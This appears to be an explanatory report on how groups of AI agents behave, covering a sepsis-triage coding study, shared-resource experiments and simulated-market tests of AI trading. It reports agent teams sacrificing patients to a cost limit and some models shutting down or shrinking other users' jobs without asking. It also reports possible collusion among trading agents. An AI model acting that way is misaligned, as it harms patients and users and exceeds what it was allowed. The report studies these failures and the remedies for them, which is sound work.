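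These results come from a model of a market and don't show that such collusion is happening now. But Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of orders that markets rely on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

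### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Even agents that work for one organisation towards one goal can do worse together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

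Srinivasan and colleagues instructed the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95% brought the average to at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

The teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't judge how safe a team will be by testing one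 agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programming agent kept to its own part of the software. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and when an agent did notice missed patients, it was less likely to fix the problem. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, and fell to four when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

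One weakness of that analysis is that the language model judging the agents' actions from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it may still have searched the bad runs more closely for neglect. These behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

The tests of possible remedies don't depend on those judgements. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

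### Agents with different users

Agents from different households or firms have no manager in common. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with groups of agents that each served a different user but shared a limited resource. The percentages in the table are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another. The first two rows show shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures show the share of urgent patients booked in time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment.

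| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue of software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Giving every agent the same order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | A firm rule to book urgent patients the same day |
| Group meals and trips | About twice as good as separate agents | – | Blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

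The agents failed in different ways. In the largest groups sharing a computing budget, most agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, even though they disrupted individual users' work.

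In tests involving group meals and trips, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents almost always passed the request to the agent that would pay, but that agent read it before paying in only 47% to 67% of runs. Telling agents not to pay early helped only a little. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. As with spending limits, enforcing the rule outside the model worked better.

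Language models helped write the scenarios, and nobody checked the AI judgements of consent against human ones. The main results are more dependable because they came directly from records of what the agents did. The remedies are harder to apply to finance, because rival firms won't let one lead agent decide who trades, and only an exchange, a payment system or a regulator can impose a rule on all of them.

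### How well a simulated market predicts a real one

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a test of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, called *Project Logos* (2026). Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will watch how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. Comparing the two groups should help show whether language models add to the herding that ordinary algorithms already cause.

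BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds that the researchers want to see how stress amplifies the models' behaviour and which interventions change it. They plan to publish the simulation's design, a framework for experiments and their observations. BIS launched the project in June 2026 and has not yet published results.

When results arrive, the size of any crash will be the least reliable of them, because it depends on how much the agents hold and how many others are ready to buy. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood had reported by September 2026 that AI agents could trade in more than 150,000 accounts. If each held $2,000, the total would be $300 million. Selling that much Apple stock would be a small part of one day's trading, but selling $30 million of a small company's shares could overwhelm the buyers. The 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation have no direct equivalent in either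 case.

Simulations that contain only AI agents also leave out people, who may behave differently. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put language models into a classic experiment in which human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The related paper *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) concludes that the models' markets are unlike human ones and that researchers shouldn't substitute one for the other. This difference is a serious problem for predicting how a market full of people will behave, but less of a problem for predicting what the agents in it will do.

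People may offset some of the herding. When Ezaki and colleagues mixed agents with human participants, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Human investors might similarly buy what agents are dumping, though they would need to react in time.

The evidence also conflicts on how alike the models are. In the real-money trading contests described earlier, models given the same instructions made very different decisions, whereas all three of Wang and Saxena's models sold on the same fake headline. Both findings could be true if models act alike only when the news is alarming. A test that covers only ordinary days would then miss the danger of models all trading the same way at once.

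Simulations are more useful for comparing controls than for predicting the size of a future crash, because researchers can repeat the same shock with and without each control. Wang and Saxena found that the automatic freeze and the loss limits worked in 15 variations of their simulated market, so the finding doesn't depend on a single run.

Brokers could easily check the simulations against real trading. After each alarming headline, a broker could measure what share of its agent accounts sold within a minute, and compare that with the share of its human customers who did. If a simulation predicted that 90% of agents would sell and only 5% did, it is wrong about how many agents sell at once, which is the result that matters most.

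### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

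In the April letter rejecting this charge, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable. She said the Bank was studying how AI investment might affect the economy, adding AI to its tests of cyberattacks and other disruptions, and working with other central banks to simulate herding. The Financial Policy Committee also judged that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly.

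Meg Hillier, the Treasury Committee's chair, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but criticised the Treasury for not yet using its power to bring major AI and cloud companies under the regulators' oversight. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reported that ministers expected to choose the first companies during the year.

The committee was unfair to describe the Bank's research as "wait and see", but it was right about testing. None of the work described in the letter would test several firms' own trading agents together. Project Logos comes closest, but it uses simulated managers rather than the systems firms run.

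Hardly any firms in the Bank of England's October survey had agents acting with limited human involvement, so the Bank could reasonably argue that there was little to test in April. But Robinhood reported 150,000 agent accounts roughly two months after it began opening them, and designing a stress test takes much longer than that. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was warning that both single agents and groups of agents had proved hard to control.

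The Bank has already run stress exercises over several rounds, in which financial firms respond as they learn what others have done. A few firms could do the same with software by connecting test copies of their trading agents to a shared simulated exchange. They wouldn't have to show one another their code, because the exchange needs only the agents' orders. The Bank could then test the agents with a false headline, a sudden price fall and a regulator's warning on separate days, and count how many sell each time.
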